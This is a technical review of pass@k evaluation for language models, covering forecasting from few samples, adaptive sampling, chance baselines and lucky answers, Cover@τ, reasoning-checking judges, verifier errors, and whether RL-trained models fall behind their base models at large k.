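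### Forecasting methods and their errors

Every forecast beyond n therefore needs an assumption about the success rates. The simplest method fits a line to the measured part of the curve on logarithmic axes and extends it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, identify several faults in this:

- The points on the curve come from the same samples, but ordinary regression treats them as independent.
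- Their variances differ, although the regression weights them equally.
- The curve may not follow a power law, or may do so only at values of k beyond the measured range.

In their tests, regression often predicted pass rates above 100%, because they fitted log(pass@k) against log k with a straight line that has no upper limit. The formula that Schaeffer and colleagues use can't exceed 100%, so this failure isn't evidence against it.

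Schaeffer and colleagues' forecasting method sorts the observed success rates into bins and fits a distribution to the number of problems in each bin, which lets them include problems with no successes. On synthetic data, it recovered the power-law exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of regression. Kazdan and colleagues found that the binning exaggerates the number of very hard problems, which makes forecasts of pass@k too low at large k.

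Their alternative is the beta-binomial model, which works directly with the success counts. If success rates follow a Beta(a, b) distribution, the probability of c successes in n samples is C(n, c) × B(c + a, n − c + b) / B(a, b). The evaluator chooses the a and b that make the observed counts most probable, then forecasts pass@k as 1 − B(a, b + k) / B(a, b). Problems with no successes need no special treatment because the formula also covers c = 0.

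Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, extend this to a mixture of up to four Beta distributions, which can represent separate groups of easy and hard problems. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues also pool information across coding problems in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*.

The measured errors come from quite different tests:

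| Method | Test | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Binned Beta (Kazdan and colleagues) | Synthetic, 64 problems, 4 samples each, k = 1,000 | 17 |
| Beta-binomial (Kazdan and colleagues) | Same | 0.4 |
| Beta-binomial (Singh and Singh) | The four Llama 3 cases above, n = 64, k = 1,000 | 0.2 to 4.2 |
| Beta mixture (Tironi and colleagues) | 104 model and benchmark pairs, n = 10, k = 60 | 2.9, for the average of pass@1 to pass@60 |

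The first two figures are square roots of the reported mean squared errors. The test favored the beta-binomial model, whose error was 0.4 points, because the synthetic success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1. That is a Beta distribution, exactly as the model assumes. On real data from mathematics, programming and jailbreaking, Kazdan and colleagues still found the model's forecasts closest to the truth, although they had also used it to choose which problems to sample more often.

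In Singh and Singh's test, the beta-binomial forecast of pass@1,000 was 1.3 to 4.2 points too low on MATH and CodeContests. On GSM8K, the forecast was off by 0.2 points, but it gave a failure rate of 0.001% when the true rate was about 0.2%. Nearly all the remaining failures came from one problem, which the model solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts. The 0.2-point error hardly affects a comparison of pass rates, but it would seriously mislead someone estimating how often a system fails.

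Even the reference values are uncertain for CodeContests, the hardest benchmark, because 87 of its 140 problems had no successes in 10,000 samples. Treating those problems as impossible gives a pass@1,000 of 28.7%, while assuming each has a small positive success rate gives about 32%.

Tironi and colleagues tested a much shorter extrapolation, from 10 samples to k = 60. Their average includes small values of k that need no extrapolation, so the error for pass@60 alone is probably larger. The plug-in formula's error, averaged the same way, was 5.1 points. With only five samples for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, the mixture's 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide and contained the 80-sample reference value for all 20 models tested. The standard estimator was more accurate than the mixture when n was at least k.

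Singh and Singh recommend reporting forecasts separately from direct estimates and checking them against held-out samples. An evaluator with 1,024 samples per problem could fit a model to the first 64, forecast pass@1,000 and compare the result with the direct estimate. A good match would support the model up to k = 1,000, but a forecast for k = 100,000 would still depend on success rates too small for the check to detect.

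### When to sample hard problems more often

When k is large, estimating pass@k for easy problems takes few samples, because pass@1,000 is practically 100% whether each sample has a 25% or a 75% chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues therefore give the next sample to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. After its first success, a problem gets no more samples until every other problem has had a success.

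They also derive the best way to allocate samples for the plug-in estimate if the success rates were known. The number of samples for a problem with success rate p should be proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2k − 1), which is largest at p = 1/(2k). For k = 1,000, a problem with p = 0.0005 should get the most samples, about 3,000 times as many as one with p = 0.01. An impossible problem should get none, but in practice nobody knows which problems are impossible, so the adaptive method keeps sampling them.

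Adaptive sampling helps most when a benchmark has many easy problems and a few very hard ones. Suppose 99 problems have success rates between 0.1 and 0.3, one has a success rate of 0.0001, and the budget is 10,000 samples. Equal allocation gives the hard problem 100 attempts, which have a 1% chance of producing a success. The adaptive method uses about 550 samples in total to solve every easy problem once. It can then spend the remaining 9,450 or so on the hard problem, which gives it a 61% chance of solving it.

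It also helped when difficulties were spread evenly, cutting the beta-binomial model's error from 0.4 points to 0.2 in the synthetic test with 64 problems. It makes little difference when most problems are hard, because few are solved early enough to free up samples for the rest. On the real benchmarks, Kazdan and colleagues couldn't separate its benefit from that of the beta-binomial model.

Evaluators who sample adaptively can't just average the observed success rates, because the results determine when sampling stops. If an evaluator samples a problem with p = 0.5 until the first success, the observed rate c/n averages 69%. The beta-binomial fit can handle unequal numbers of samples if attempts are independent and p stays fixed. But if the Beta distribution describes the benchmark poorly, the forecast can still converge to the wrong value, however many samples the evaluator draws.

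## Why very large k makes almost any model look capable

Even an accurate pass@k can mislead when k is very large. If a model's success rate p on a problem is above zero, the chance that all k attempts fail, (1 − p)^k, approaches zero as k grows, so pass@k approaches 100%. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) concludes that pass@k at large k fails to separate ability from chance and is a poor measure of a model's reasoning boundary, the set of problems it solves at least once within a stated number of attempts.

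### What the limit proves

The limit of pass@k as k grows doesn't show how well a model performs at any k small enough to run. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a positive probability, so without truncation it has some chance of writing any text, including a correct solution to every problem. The same is true of a program that picks tokens uniformly at random. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 10^518 possible texts of 100 tokens, so the program would need about 10^518 attempts on average to produce a particular one. Even if 10^100 of those texts were correct solutions, it would need about 10^418 attempts on average to produce any of them.

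In practice, the number of attempts needed depends on p. A model needs about 0.69/p attempts for an even chance of at least one success, which is 690 attempts if p is 0.1% and 690 million if p is one in a billion.

Brown and colleagues note in *Large Language Monkeys* that repeated sampling is only practical if it finds solutions within a feasible budget. In their results, Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of a set of MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. According to *Pythia* (2023), the model scored 51.2% on the two-option reasoning test WinoGrande after 93,000 training steps, just above the 50% expected from guessing.

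On programming problems from CodeContests, however, every Pythia model scored zero after 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little code in training. Another likely reason is that a short numerical answer is much easier to produce by chance than a program that passes a set of tests.

Top-p truncation and limits on answer length can also make the chance of a correct answer exactly zero for some problems, and pass@k then levels off below 100%. Yue and colleagues sampled with a top-p threshold of 0.95 and a limit of 16,384 tokens, so their models might not have reached 100% even with unlimited attempts.

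### Lucky answers and chance baselines

A more practical concern is that most verifiers for mathematics check only the final answer, which a model can get right by accident. Suppose a program ignores the problem and picks uniformly among m possible answers. Its success rate is 1/m, so its pass@k is 1 − (1 − 1/m)^k:

| Possible answers | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 128 | k = 256 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
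| 4 (multiple choice) | 90% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 30 | 24% | 66% | 98.7% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000 (AIME) | 0.8% | 3% | 12% | 23% | 64% |

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so there are 1,000 possible answers. The row for 30 answers is for a test set of probability problems that Dragoi and colleagues took from OMEGA, a collection of computer-generated mathematics problems. The correct answers in this test set take only 30 different values. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, their model before RL training, reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 attempts.

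A uniform guesser would almost certainly have scored 100% too, and the evaluation checked only final answers, so the result doesn't show whether the model reasoned correctly or guessed.

To calculate a chance baseline for a real benchmark:

1. Estimate g, the probability that a guess matches the correct answer, for each problem.
2. Calculate 1 − (1 − g)^k for each problem.
3. Average the results.

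Estimating g is hard because models don't guess uniformly. They may favor small or round numbers, or numbers that appear in the problem, and a common mistake can lead many attempts to the same wrong answer. Suppose guesses are right 0.1% of the time on average across a benchmark. If the rate is the same on every problem, pass@1,024 is 64%. If the rate is 1% on a tenth of the problems and zero on the rest, pass@1,024 is only 10%. The uniform baseline is therefore a rough guide, and luck could contribute more or less than it predicts.

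Yue and colleagues looked for guessable problems in the 2024 AIME by telling Qwen2.5-7B-Base to answer without any reasoning and sampling its answers many times. They removed problems that the model answered correctly only occasionally, in less than about 5% of samples. They kept problems that it often answered correctly, since these were probably easy enough to solve properly. On the remaining 18 of the 30 problems, the base model's pass@k still caught up with that of its RL-trained version. An evaluator could estimate g from the same kind of direct answers.

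Papers differ widely in the largest k they use. *AGPO* (2026) still treats pass@k at a sufficiently large k as a measure of the reasoning boundary. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32, arguing that a much larger k gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by luck. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) stops at k = 8 to limit computation. A low k only partly solves the problem of lucky answers. At k = 32, a uniform guesser scores 3% on AIME but 66% on problems with 30 possible answers.

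### Requiring a minimum success rate

Dragoi and colleagues propose a different measure, Cover@τ, which is the fraction of problems on which a model's success rate is at least τ. An evaluator can estimate it by counting the problems with c/n at or above τ and dividing by the total number of problems. A model that guesses uniformly among 30 possible answers has a success rate of 3.3% on every problem, so its Cover@0.02 is 100% but its Cover@0.2 is zero. τ must therefore be above the chance rate to exclude guessing.

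They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. For one problem, the slope of 1 − (1 − p)^k as a function of p is k(1 − p)^(k − 1), and the function is zero at p = 0. Its value at p is therefore the integral of the slope from 0 to p:

1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫₀^p k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) dτ

A threshold τ contributes to this integral only if p is at least τ. When we average over the benchmark, each threshold therefore counts in proportion to the fraction of problems with p at or above it, which is Cover@τ:

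pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) × Cover@τ dτ

The weight k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) is the density of the Beta(1, k) distribution. At k = 1, every threshold has the same weight, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. As k grows, the weight moves toward zero:

| k | Half the weight is on thresholds below | 99% of the weight is on thresholds below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99% |
| 10 | 6.7% | 37% |
| 128 | 0.54% | 3.5% |
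| 1,024 | 0.07% | 0.45% |

Pass@1,024 therefore barely distinguishes a model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts from one that solves it in 90%.

Dragoi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two models. Model A has p = 0.5 on every problem, while model B always solves half of them and never solves the rest. A has the higher pass@k at every k above 1, but its Cover@τ is 100% up to τ = 0.5 and zero above it, while B's is 50% at every threshold above zero. B is therefore the better model for anyone who needs a success rate above 50%.

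If one model's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every threshold, its pass@k is also at least as high at every k. The example shows that the reverse is false. The exact pass@k values for every k determine the whole distribution of success rates, so together they contain the same information as the complete Cover@τ curve. A single value at large k leaves out most of that information.

Their experiments compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five RL-trained versions, on problems that differed in kind from the training problems. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that works with the probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens. KL-Cov adds a penalty that helps keep the model's outputs varied, and Unlikeliness gives extra reward to correct answers that the model considered improbable. The table shows percentages for an integration task from Reasoning Gym, another source of computer-generated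 problems, and averages over five OMEGA tasks:

| Model | Integration: pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 | OMEGA: pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 49.7 | 55.7 | 39.7 | 8.3 | 14.9 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 59.7 | 66.0 | 48.7 | 17.9 | 22.7 | 12.0 |
| GSPO | 56.1 | 57.7 | 48.0 | 18.0 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| PPO | 57.9 | 60.0 | 55.7 | 18.4 | 22.7 | 13.7 |
| KL-Cov | 58.6 | 62.0 | 56.3 | 28.3 | 33.6 | 23.3 |
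| Unlikeliness | 44.0 | 51.7 | 34.0 | 17.0 | 20.9 | 11.9 |

On the integration task, GRPO ranks first at pass@1 and Cover@0.2, but KL-Cov and PPO overtake it at Cover@0.8. On OMEGA, KL-Cov leads on all three measures, while GRPO is fourth at pass@1 and Cover@0.8 and tied for second at Cover@0.2. The table gives no error bars, and the OMEGA pass@1 scores of GRPO, GSPO and PPO are within about half a point of each other, so changes in their order may be noise. It is much clearer that the model was unreliable before RL. It solved 14.9% of the OMEGA problems at least a fifth of the time, but only 1.1% at least four-fifths of the time.

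G-Pass@k, an older measure of reliability, is the probability that at least a fraction τ of k samples are correct. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) explains how it relates to other metrics. If τ is no more than 1/k, one success is enough and G-Pass@k equals pass@k. If τ = 1, all k samples must be correct, and the estimate from c successes in n samples is C(c, k)/C(n, k). If each sample is correct with probability p = 0.8 and k = 4, the probability of at least one success is 99.8%, of at least two 97%, and of all four 41%. A related score, mG-Pass@k, combines the results for thresholds from 0.5 to 1.

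Cover@τ and G-Pass@k measure reliability, but a model can succeed rarely without succeeding by luck. Codex wrote a correct program for the string-decoding task in 0.5% of its attempts, yet the task would count as unsolved under Cover@0.2. Dragoi and colleagues also acknowledge that a model would still score well if it reliably got right answers from flawed reasoning.

### Checking the reasoning with another model

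Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose CoT-Pass@K in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Under this metric, a sample is a success only if the final answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer, are both correct. The standard estimator still applies, where c is the number of samples that meet both conditions.

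Because checking every chain by hand would cost too much, they used an 8-billion-parameter language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, as a judge. They prompted it to look for calculation, logical and conceptual errors and missing steps, even when the final answer was right. They ran the judge three times on each chain and calculated scores under three rules, which required approval in at least one run, in a majority of runs or in all three.

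One AIME problem, about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola, shows what such a judge can catch. The correct answer is 480. The base model wrongly assumed that the rhombus had to be a square. A correct calculation for the square would have given 960, but the model also misplaced a point and arrived at 480. An ordinary answer checker accepts this solution, but the judge identified both mistakes.

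Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RL training on about 17,000 mathematics problems. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the base model caught up under pass@K, but the RL-trained model stayed clearly ahead under CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024. The gap was larger for the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training cutoff.

The advantage was much less clear on other tests. On MATH-500 and AMC23, another set of competition problems, the base model also found valid solutions when it had enough attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the RL-trained model showed no improvement. A separate comparison started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Further RL training produced no clear gap between the two models on AIME at large K, even under CoT-Pass@K.

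To analyze lucky answers, Wen and colleagues split the success rate into two parts. Let q be the probability that a chain is correct, α the probability that a correct chain leads to the right answer, and β the probability that a flawed chain does. Then

p = qα + (1 − q)β

Even if a model never reasons correctly (q = 0), its pass@k approaches 100% as k grows, provided that β, the chance that incorrect reasoning reaches the right answer, is above zero. If α, the chance that correct reasoning reaches the right answer, is greater than β, GRPO provably favors correct chains on average, as long as the group of rollouts is large and contains both successes and failures. RL training could therefore lower pass@k at large k by removing lucky answers, without reducing the model's real ability.

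Flawed chains don't disappear, however. After 400 steps of a similar training run, the model answered many training questions correctly almost every time. For the median such question, the judge still found errors in about 30% of the solutions with correct answers.

The AIME result depends heavily on the judge. If the judge approves some flawed chains, luck can also raise CoT-Pass@K as K grows. Suppose a model has no valid method for a problem but gets the right answer once in 1,000 attempts, and the judge approves 10% of those solutions. Plain pass@1,024 would be 64%, and CoT-Pass@1,024 would be about 10%, whereas with a perfect judge it would be zero. Requiring three approvals per solution would reduce CoT-Pass@1,024 to 0.1% if the judge's errors were independent, but a judge that misses a mistake once may well miss it again.

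Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the judge makes errors, and they inspected some of its decisions by hand. They focused on problems with a low but positive pass@K and a CoT-Pass@K of zero. This check can find valid solutions the judge rejected, but not flawed solutions it approved.

The judge could also favor one model's style. Because its instructions count missing steps as errors, it might reject a short but sound solution from the base model and approve the same method when the RL-trained model writes it out in full. A chain with an error can still be useful as training data. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on chains from different stages of RL training, later chains generally led to better AIME scores, whether or not the judge had found errors in them.

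### Hand checks of rare successes

Human graders have also found many right answers with flawed reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check each step of solutions from Llama and Qwen models. Flawed solutions made up a larger share of the correct answers on harder benchmarks. These solutions also inflated pass@N more than the accuracy of a single answer chosen by a reward model, a model trained to score solutions. GPT-4o and two open models did poorly when asked to find the flaws people had identified. The study used models from 2024 and didn't test those that write long chains of reasoning, so its results may not apply to current models.

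Yue and colleagues asked a narrower question that matters more for the reasoning boundary. For each problem that a model solved in less than 5% of its attempts, they checked whether at least one of the successful attempts had a valid chain:

| Problems | Base model | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, without guessable problems | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
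| Mathematics with images | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The AIME figure for the base model leaves out a seventh problem because its solution skipped steps and the graders couldn't decide whether it was valid.

One valid chain is enough to show that the model can solve a problem, even if most of its other successes were lucky. These checks are therefore good evidence that the base model's rare successes weren't all accidents. But the AIME sample is very small, so five out of six is compatible with a true share from about 36% to nearly 100%.

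Brown and colleagues found something similar when they graded 105 chains of thought in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had reached the expected answer on GSM8K problems. They judged 96 correct and six incorrect. The other three came from a problem whose reference answer was wrong. Of the 15 chains from problems that the model solved in no more than 10% of its attempts, 11 were correct and three were those affected by the wrong reference answer.

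Yue and colleagues also respond to the objection that pass@k always approaches 100% as k grows. They agree that random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution if k were astronomically large, but their base models succeeded with 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run. This answers the objection, but it doesn't rule out lucky answers, because guessing uniformly at random would also score 64% on AIME with 1,024 attempts. Only the hand checks and the removal of guessable problems address lucky answers.

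Yue and colleagues' findings don't directly contradict those of Wen and colleagues. The AIME hand checks used a 7-billion-parameter model and left out guessable problems, while Wen and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model on the full AIME. Graders may also disagree about what counts as a valid chain. Yue and colleagues present one base-model solution as correct although it gives one sum as 1,924 instead of 2,024 and another as 805 instead of 905. A lenient grader would accept this solution because the method is sound and the two errors cancel, giving the right final answer of 73, but a strict grader would reject it for its arithmetic.

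### Errors in the verifier

A verifier can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative), and these errors have very different effects at large k. If s is the model's true success rate, f the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and r the probability that it rejects a correct one, the recorded success rate is s(1 − r) + (1 − s)f.

| Case | Recorded pass@1 | Recorded pass@1,024 |
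|---|---|---|
| s = 1%, no verifier errors | 1% | nearly 100% |
| s = 1%, half of correct samples rejected | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| s = 0, one in 1,000 wrong samples accepted | 0.1% | 64% |

More attempts make up for random false negatives, because one of the correct samples will probably get through. They can't help if the verifier rejects every correct solution to a problem, for example because the reference answer is wrong. More attempts also make false positives worse, because they give the verifier more wrong samples that it could accept.

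Yue and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to pass all the unit tests for a programming problem by guessing, but weak tests can accept wrong programs. If every test for a yes-or-no problem expects "yes", a program that always prints "yes" will pass. Wang, Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Stroebl and colleagues, in which flawed verifiers caused true accuracy on coding tasks to fall as the number of attempts increased.

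Tests can also be inconsistent or too strict. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, had tests that could give different results for the same program. Two problems involved Python sets, which have no fixed order, so some solutions passed only when the items happened to be in the expected order. The overall results were similar after all the affected problems were removed.

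In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems with known Python solutions had tests that rejected at least one supposedly correct solution. Some tests accepted only one of several valid outputs, and others used inputs that the problem statement had ruled out. With such tests, a model's correct solution passes only if it also happens to produce the output the tests expect.

Formal proofs avoid most of these problems because a proof checker verifies every step. Brown and colleagues tested Llama 3 models on 130 MATH problems that people had translated into the proof language Lean. Pass@k also rose with more attempts on these problems, so repeated sampling can find valid solutions as well as lucky answers.

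For ordinary mathematics problems, matching the final answer is harder than it looks. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, found seven faults in answer checkers while building a benchmark of problems that base models fail to solve. They compared eight checkers from common training and evaluation tools:

| Fault | Example | Checkers affected, at least partly |
|---|---|---|
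| Reads only one of several valid answers | The answer is "5 or 13" | 8 |
| Reads an intermediate result | 50, then 100, then the correct 150 | 6 |
| Lets a later wrong answer replace a correct one | The correct 42, then 84 | 5 |
| Ignores a correction | 20, corrected to 25 | 4 |
| Requires a particular order | "5, 3, 4" instead of "3, 4, 5" | 7 |
| Requires a phrase such as "Answer:" | A boxed 4 without the phrase | 2 |
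| Requires the full text of a multiple-choice option | "C" instead of "C)1000" | 8 |

Most of these faults cause false negatives, but fixing them can create false positives. Mayilvahanan and colleagues say that a checker should accept the correct 42 in the third example even though the model later gives 84. That rule lets a model make several guesses in one attempt. A uniform guesser that listed four different answers in each attempt would raise its pass@256 on AIME from 23% to 64%.

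## Comparing a base model with its RL-trained version

To find out what RL changed, researchers plot pass@k for a base model and its RL-trained version on the same problems. The trained model usually leads at k = 1, but the base model's curve often rises faster. The crossover is the value of k beyond which the base model has the higher pass@k.

### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, and RL makes the model much better at 80 of them and worse at 10:

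| Problems | Success rate before RL | Success rate after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

These success rates give the following pass@k curves:

| k | 1 | 10 | 33 | 100 | 256 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.1% | 53.1% | 80.4% | 86.3% | 89.2% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| After RL | 72.0% | 80.1% | 80.3% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 86.3% | 90.0% |

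At small k, the trained model leads because it solves more of the 80 easier problems. By k = 33 the base model solves nearly all of those too, and it is just ahead because it solves more of the ten hard problems. The base model's lead peaks at 7 points near k = 255 and then shrinks, because both models can solve the same 90 problems given enough attempts.

A crossover therefore doesn't prove that RL has made any problem unsolvable for the model. In this example, RL only cut a success rate from 1% to 0.1%. If it had cut the rate to zero, the trained model's pass@k would have stayed at 80% for every large k. A few hundred failed attempts at a problem can't show whether the model's success rate is 0.1% or zero.

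The curves can also cross more than once. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, constructs cases with up to six crossings, so a base model that leads at the largest k in a graph may not lead at even larger k.

### The study by Yue and colleagues

The best-known evidence for the crossover comes from Yue and colleagues, who published their study in April 2025. For the main comparisons, they mostly took RL-trained models that other groups had released and tested them against their starting models:

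| Task | Starting models | RL training projects | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama 3.1 8B | SimpleRL-Zoo, Oat-Zero, DAPO | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Code-R1, DeepCoder | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | EasyR1 | MathVista, MathVision |

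Both models used temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and the same prompt, which contained no worked examples. The number of samples per problem equaled the largest k in each graph, usually 128 or 1,024.

On the mathematics benchmarks, the RL-trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. The pattern was similar on programming and image problems. The Minerva results for Qwen2.5-7B show how RL can raise pass@k at small k and lower it at large k. After RL, there were more problems that the model solved on almost every attempt, but also more that it never solved.

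Yue and colleagues then asked whether the base model could already have written the trained model's solutions. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × the sum of log P(token | problem and earlier tokens))

Yue and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of two AIME problems from Qwen2.5-7B, and 16 more to each from its RL-trained version. Under the base model, the trained model's responses had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses. They concluded that the base model was highly likely to generate such responses.

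Two problems are a small sample, and perplexity averages over tokens, so it can hide a rare but decisive step. If the base model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. Lowering one of those probabilities to one in a million makes the whole text 900,000 times less likely but raises the perplexity only to 1.13. Repeating parts of the question also lowers perplexity without making the reasoning any more familiar to the model.

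To compare RL methods, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, with 8 rollouts per problem. They defined the sampling efficiency gap as the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. A gap of zero would mean the trained model solved as many problems in one attempt as the base model did in 256.

| Method | Omni-MATH test: pass@1 | Omni-MATH test: pass@256 | Gap | MATH500: pass@256 |
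|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | | 96.2 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 | 44.0 | 97.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 42.3 | 97.2 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 45.3 | 96.6 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 41.0 | 97.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 41.1 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 42.6 | 96.4 |

The paper's text puts the gap at 42.6 to 43.9 points, which would mean the six methods differ by about one point. The detailed scores imply a wider range, 41.0 to 45.3, but the gap is still more than 40 points for all six methods.

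These scores don't show a consistent crossover by k = 256. Three of the six methods slightly beat the base model on the Omni-MATH test, and all six did on MATH500. The evidence for a decline at large k is stronger with longer training. Between steps 150 and 450 of the GRPO run, pass@1 on the Omni-MATH test rose from 25.1% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 68.3% to 63.9%.

Increasing the rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 slightly improved the trained model's pass@k at large k, but the base model still overtook it. Yue and colleagues had the resources for only 220 steps at this setting, and the model was still improving, so the test doesn't show what more rollouts would achieve in a full run.

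Yue and colleagues got a different result from distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, scored well above its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, across the whole pass@k curve. They concluded that distillation can add new reasoning patterns, while current RLVR stays within those of the base model. The result shows that further training can raise a network of that size above the base model's pass@k. But the teacher was a far larger model that had also gone through RL, so the comparison doesn't isolate the difference between RL and supervised learning.

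The paper was a best-paper runner-up at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. In their talk there, Yue and colleagues said they had seen the same pattern in models of up to 72 billion parameters and in Magistral Medium, a reasoning model from Mistral. They also worded their conclusion more cautiously, saying that RL-trained models don't surpass their base models at large k and that current RLVR rarely expands the reasoning boundary. This wording fits their scores better than the paper's claim that base models consistently pull ahead.

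### Testing whether a crossover is real

Two pass@k curves can cross because of sampling noise. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, bootstraps the problems to put a 95% confidence band around the whole curve of pass@k differences between two models. A crossover counts as supported only if the band lies entirely above zero at some small k and entirely below zero at a larger one.

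Yang first tested nine published RL-trained models on 1,000 mathematics problems, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Four were SimpleRL-Zoo models from Yue and colleagues' study. All four had pass@k curves that crossed those of their base models, at values of k between 25 and 74, but only the 7B Qwen model met the criterion, and only narrowly. None of the nine met it after a correction for testing many models.

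This doesn't show that the earlier crossovers were noise. Of the four models, the three Qwen ones trailed by an estimated 1.7 to 2.5 points at k = 128, and 1,000 problems may be too few to confirm losses of that size. The test also did not include Minerva, where Yue and colleagues found their 9-point gap.

For a cleaner test, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems, removed any overlap with the training data of one of the models, DeepScaleR, and allowed about 32,000 tokens per answer. The table shows how far each trained model was ahead of its base model, in percentage points:

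| RL-trained model | k = 1 | k = 128 | Supported crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes, the base model moves ahead between k = 11 and 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes, between k = 12 and 63 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

Yang also trained four versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO and tested them on 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the base model near k = 200 and were still behind at k = 4,096, while a version with supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead of it throughout. Real crossovers therefore occur in small models, but RL doesn't always produce them.

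### What a crossover means

Yue and colleagues take the crossover as evidence that RL only re-weights solutions the base model already had. Liu states this view most precisely, treating a language model as a mixture of strategies whose weights add up to one. Training multiplies each strategy's weight by exp(τf), then rescales the weights to sum to one. Here f is the strategy's average success rate over all problems, and τ measures the amount of training.

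Suppose a model chooses strategy A with probability 0.9 and strategy B with probability 0.1 on each attempt. Strategy A always solves 80 of 100 problems, and strategy B always solves the other 20. Pass@1 is 74% and pass@50 is 99.9%. Training with τ = 4 changes the probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01, which raises pass@1 to 79% but lowers pass@50 to 88%.

Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, every gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem. If, in addition, only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest problems, a crossover is certain. There may be no loss when one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem.

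This argument's main weakness is its assumption that training changes only the weights on existing strategies. Real training changes the network's parameters, which could also make a strategy more accurate or combine two strategies. The theorem shows what follows if RL only re-weights strategies, but it can't show that this is all RL does. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) suggests testing this more directly by checking whether problems unsolved before training become solvable with the same large number of attempts.

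Alternatively, the base model may score higher at large k merely because its answers are more varied. Suppose a trained model always gives the same answer to a problem and is right on 85% of problems, so its pass@k is 85% at every k. A base model with a 10% success rate on 95% of the problems would overtake it at k = 22, although each of its attempts is far less likely to be correct.

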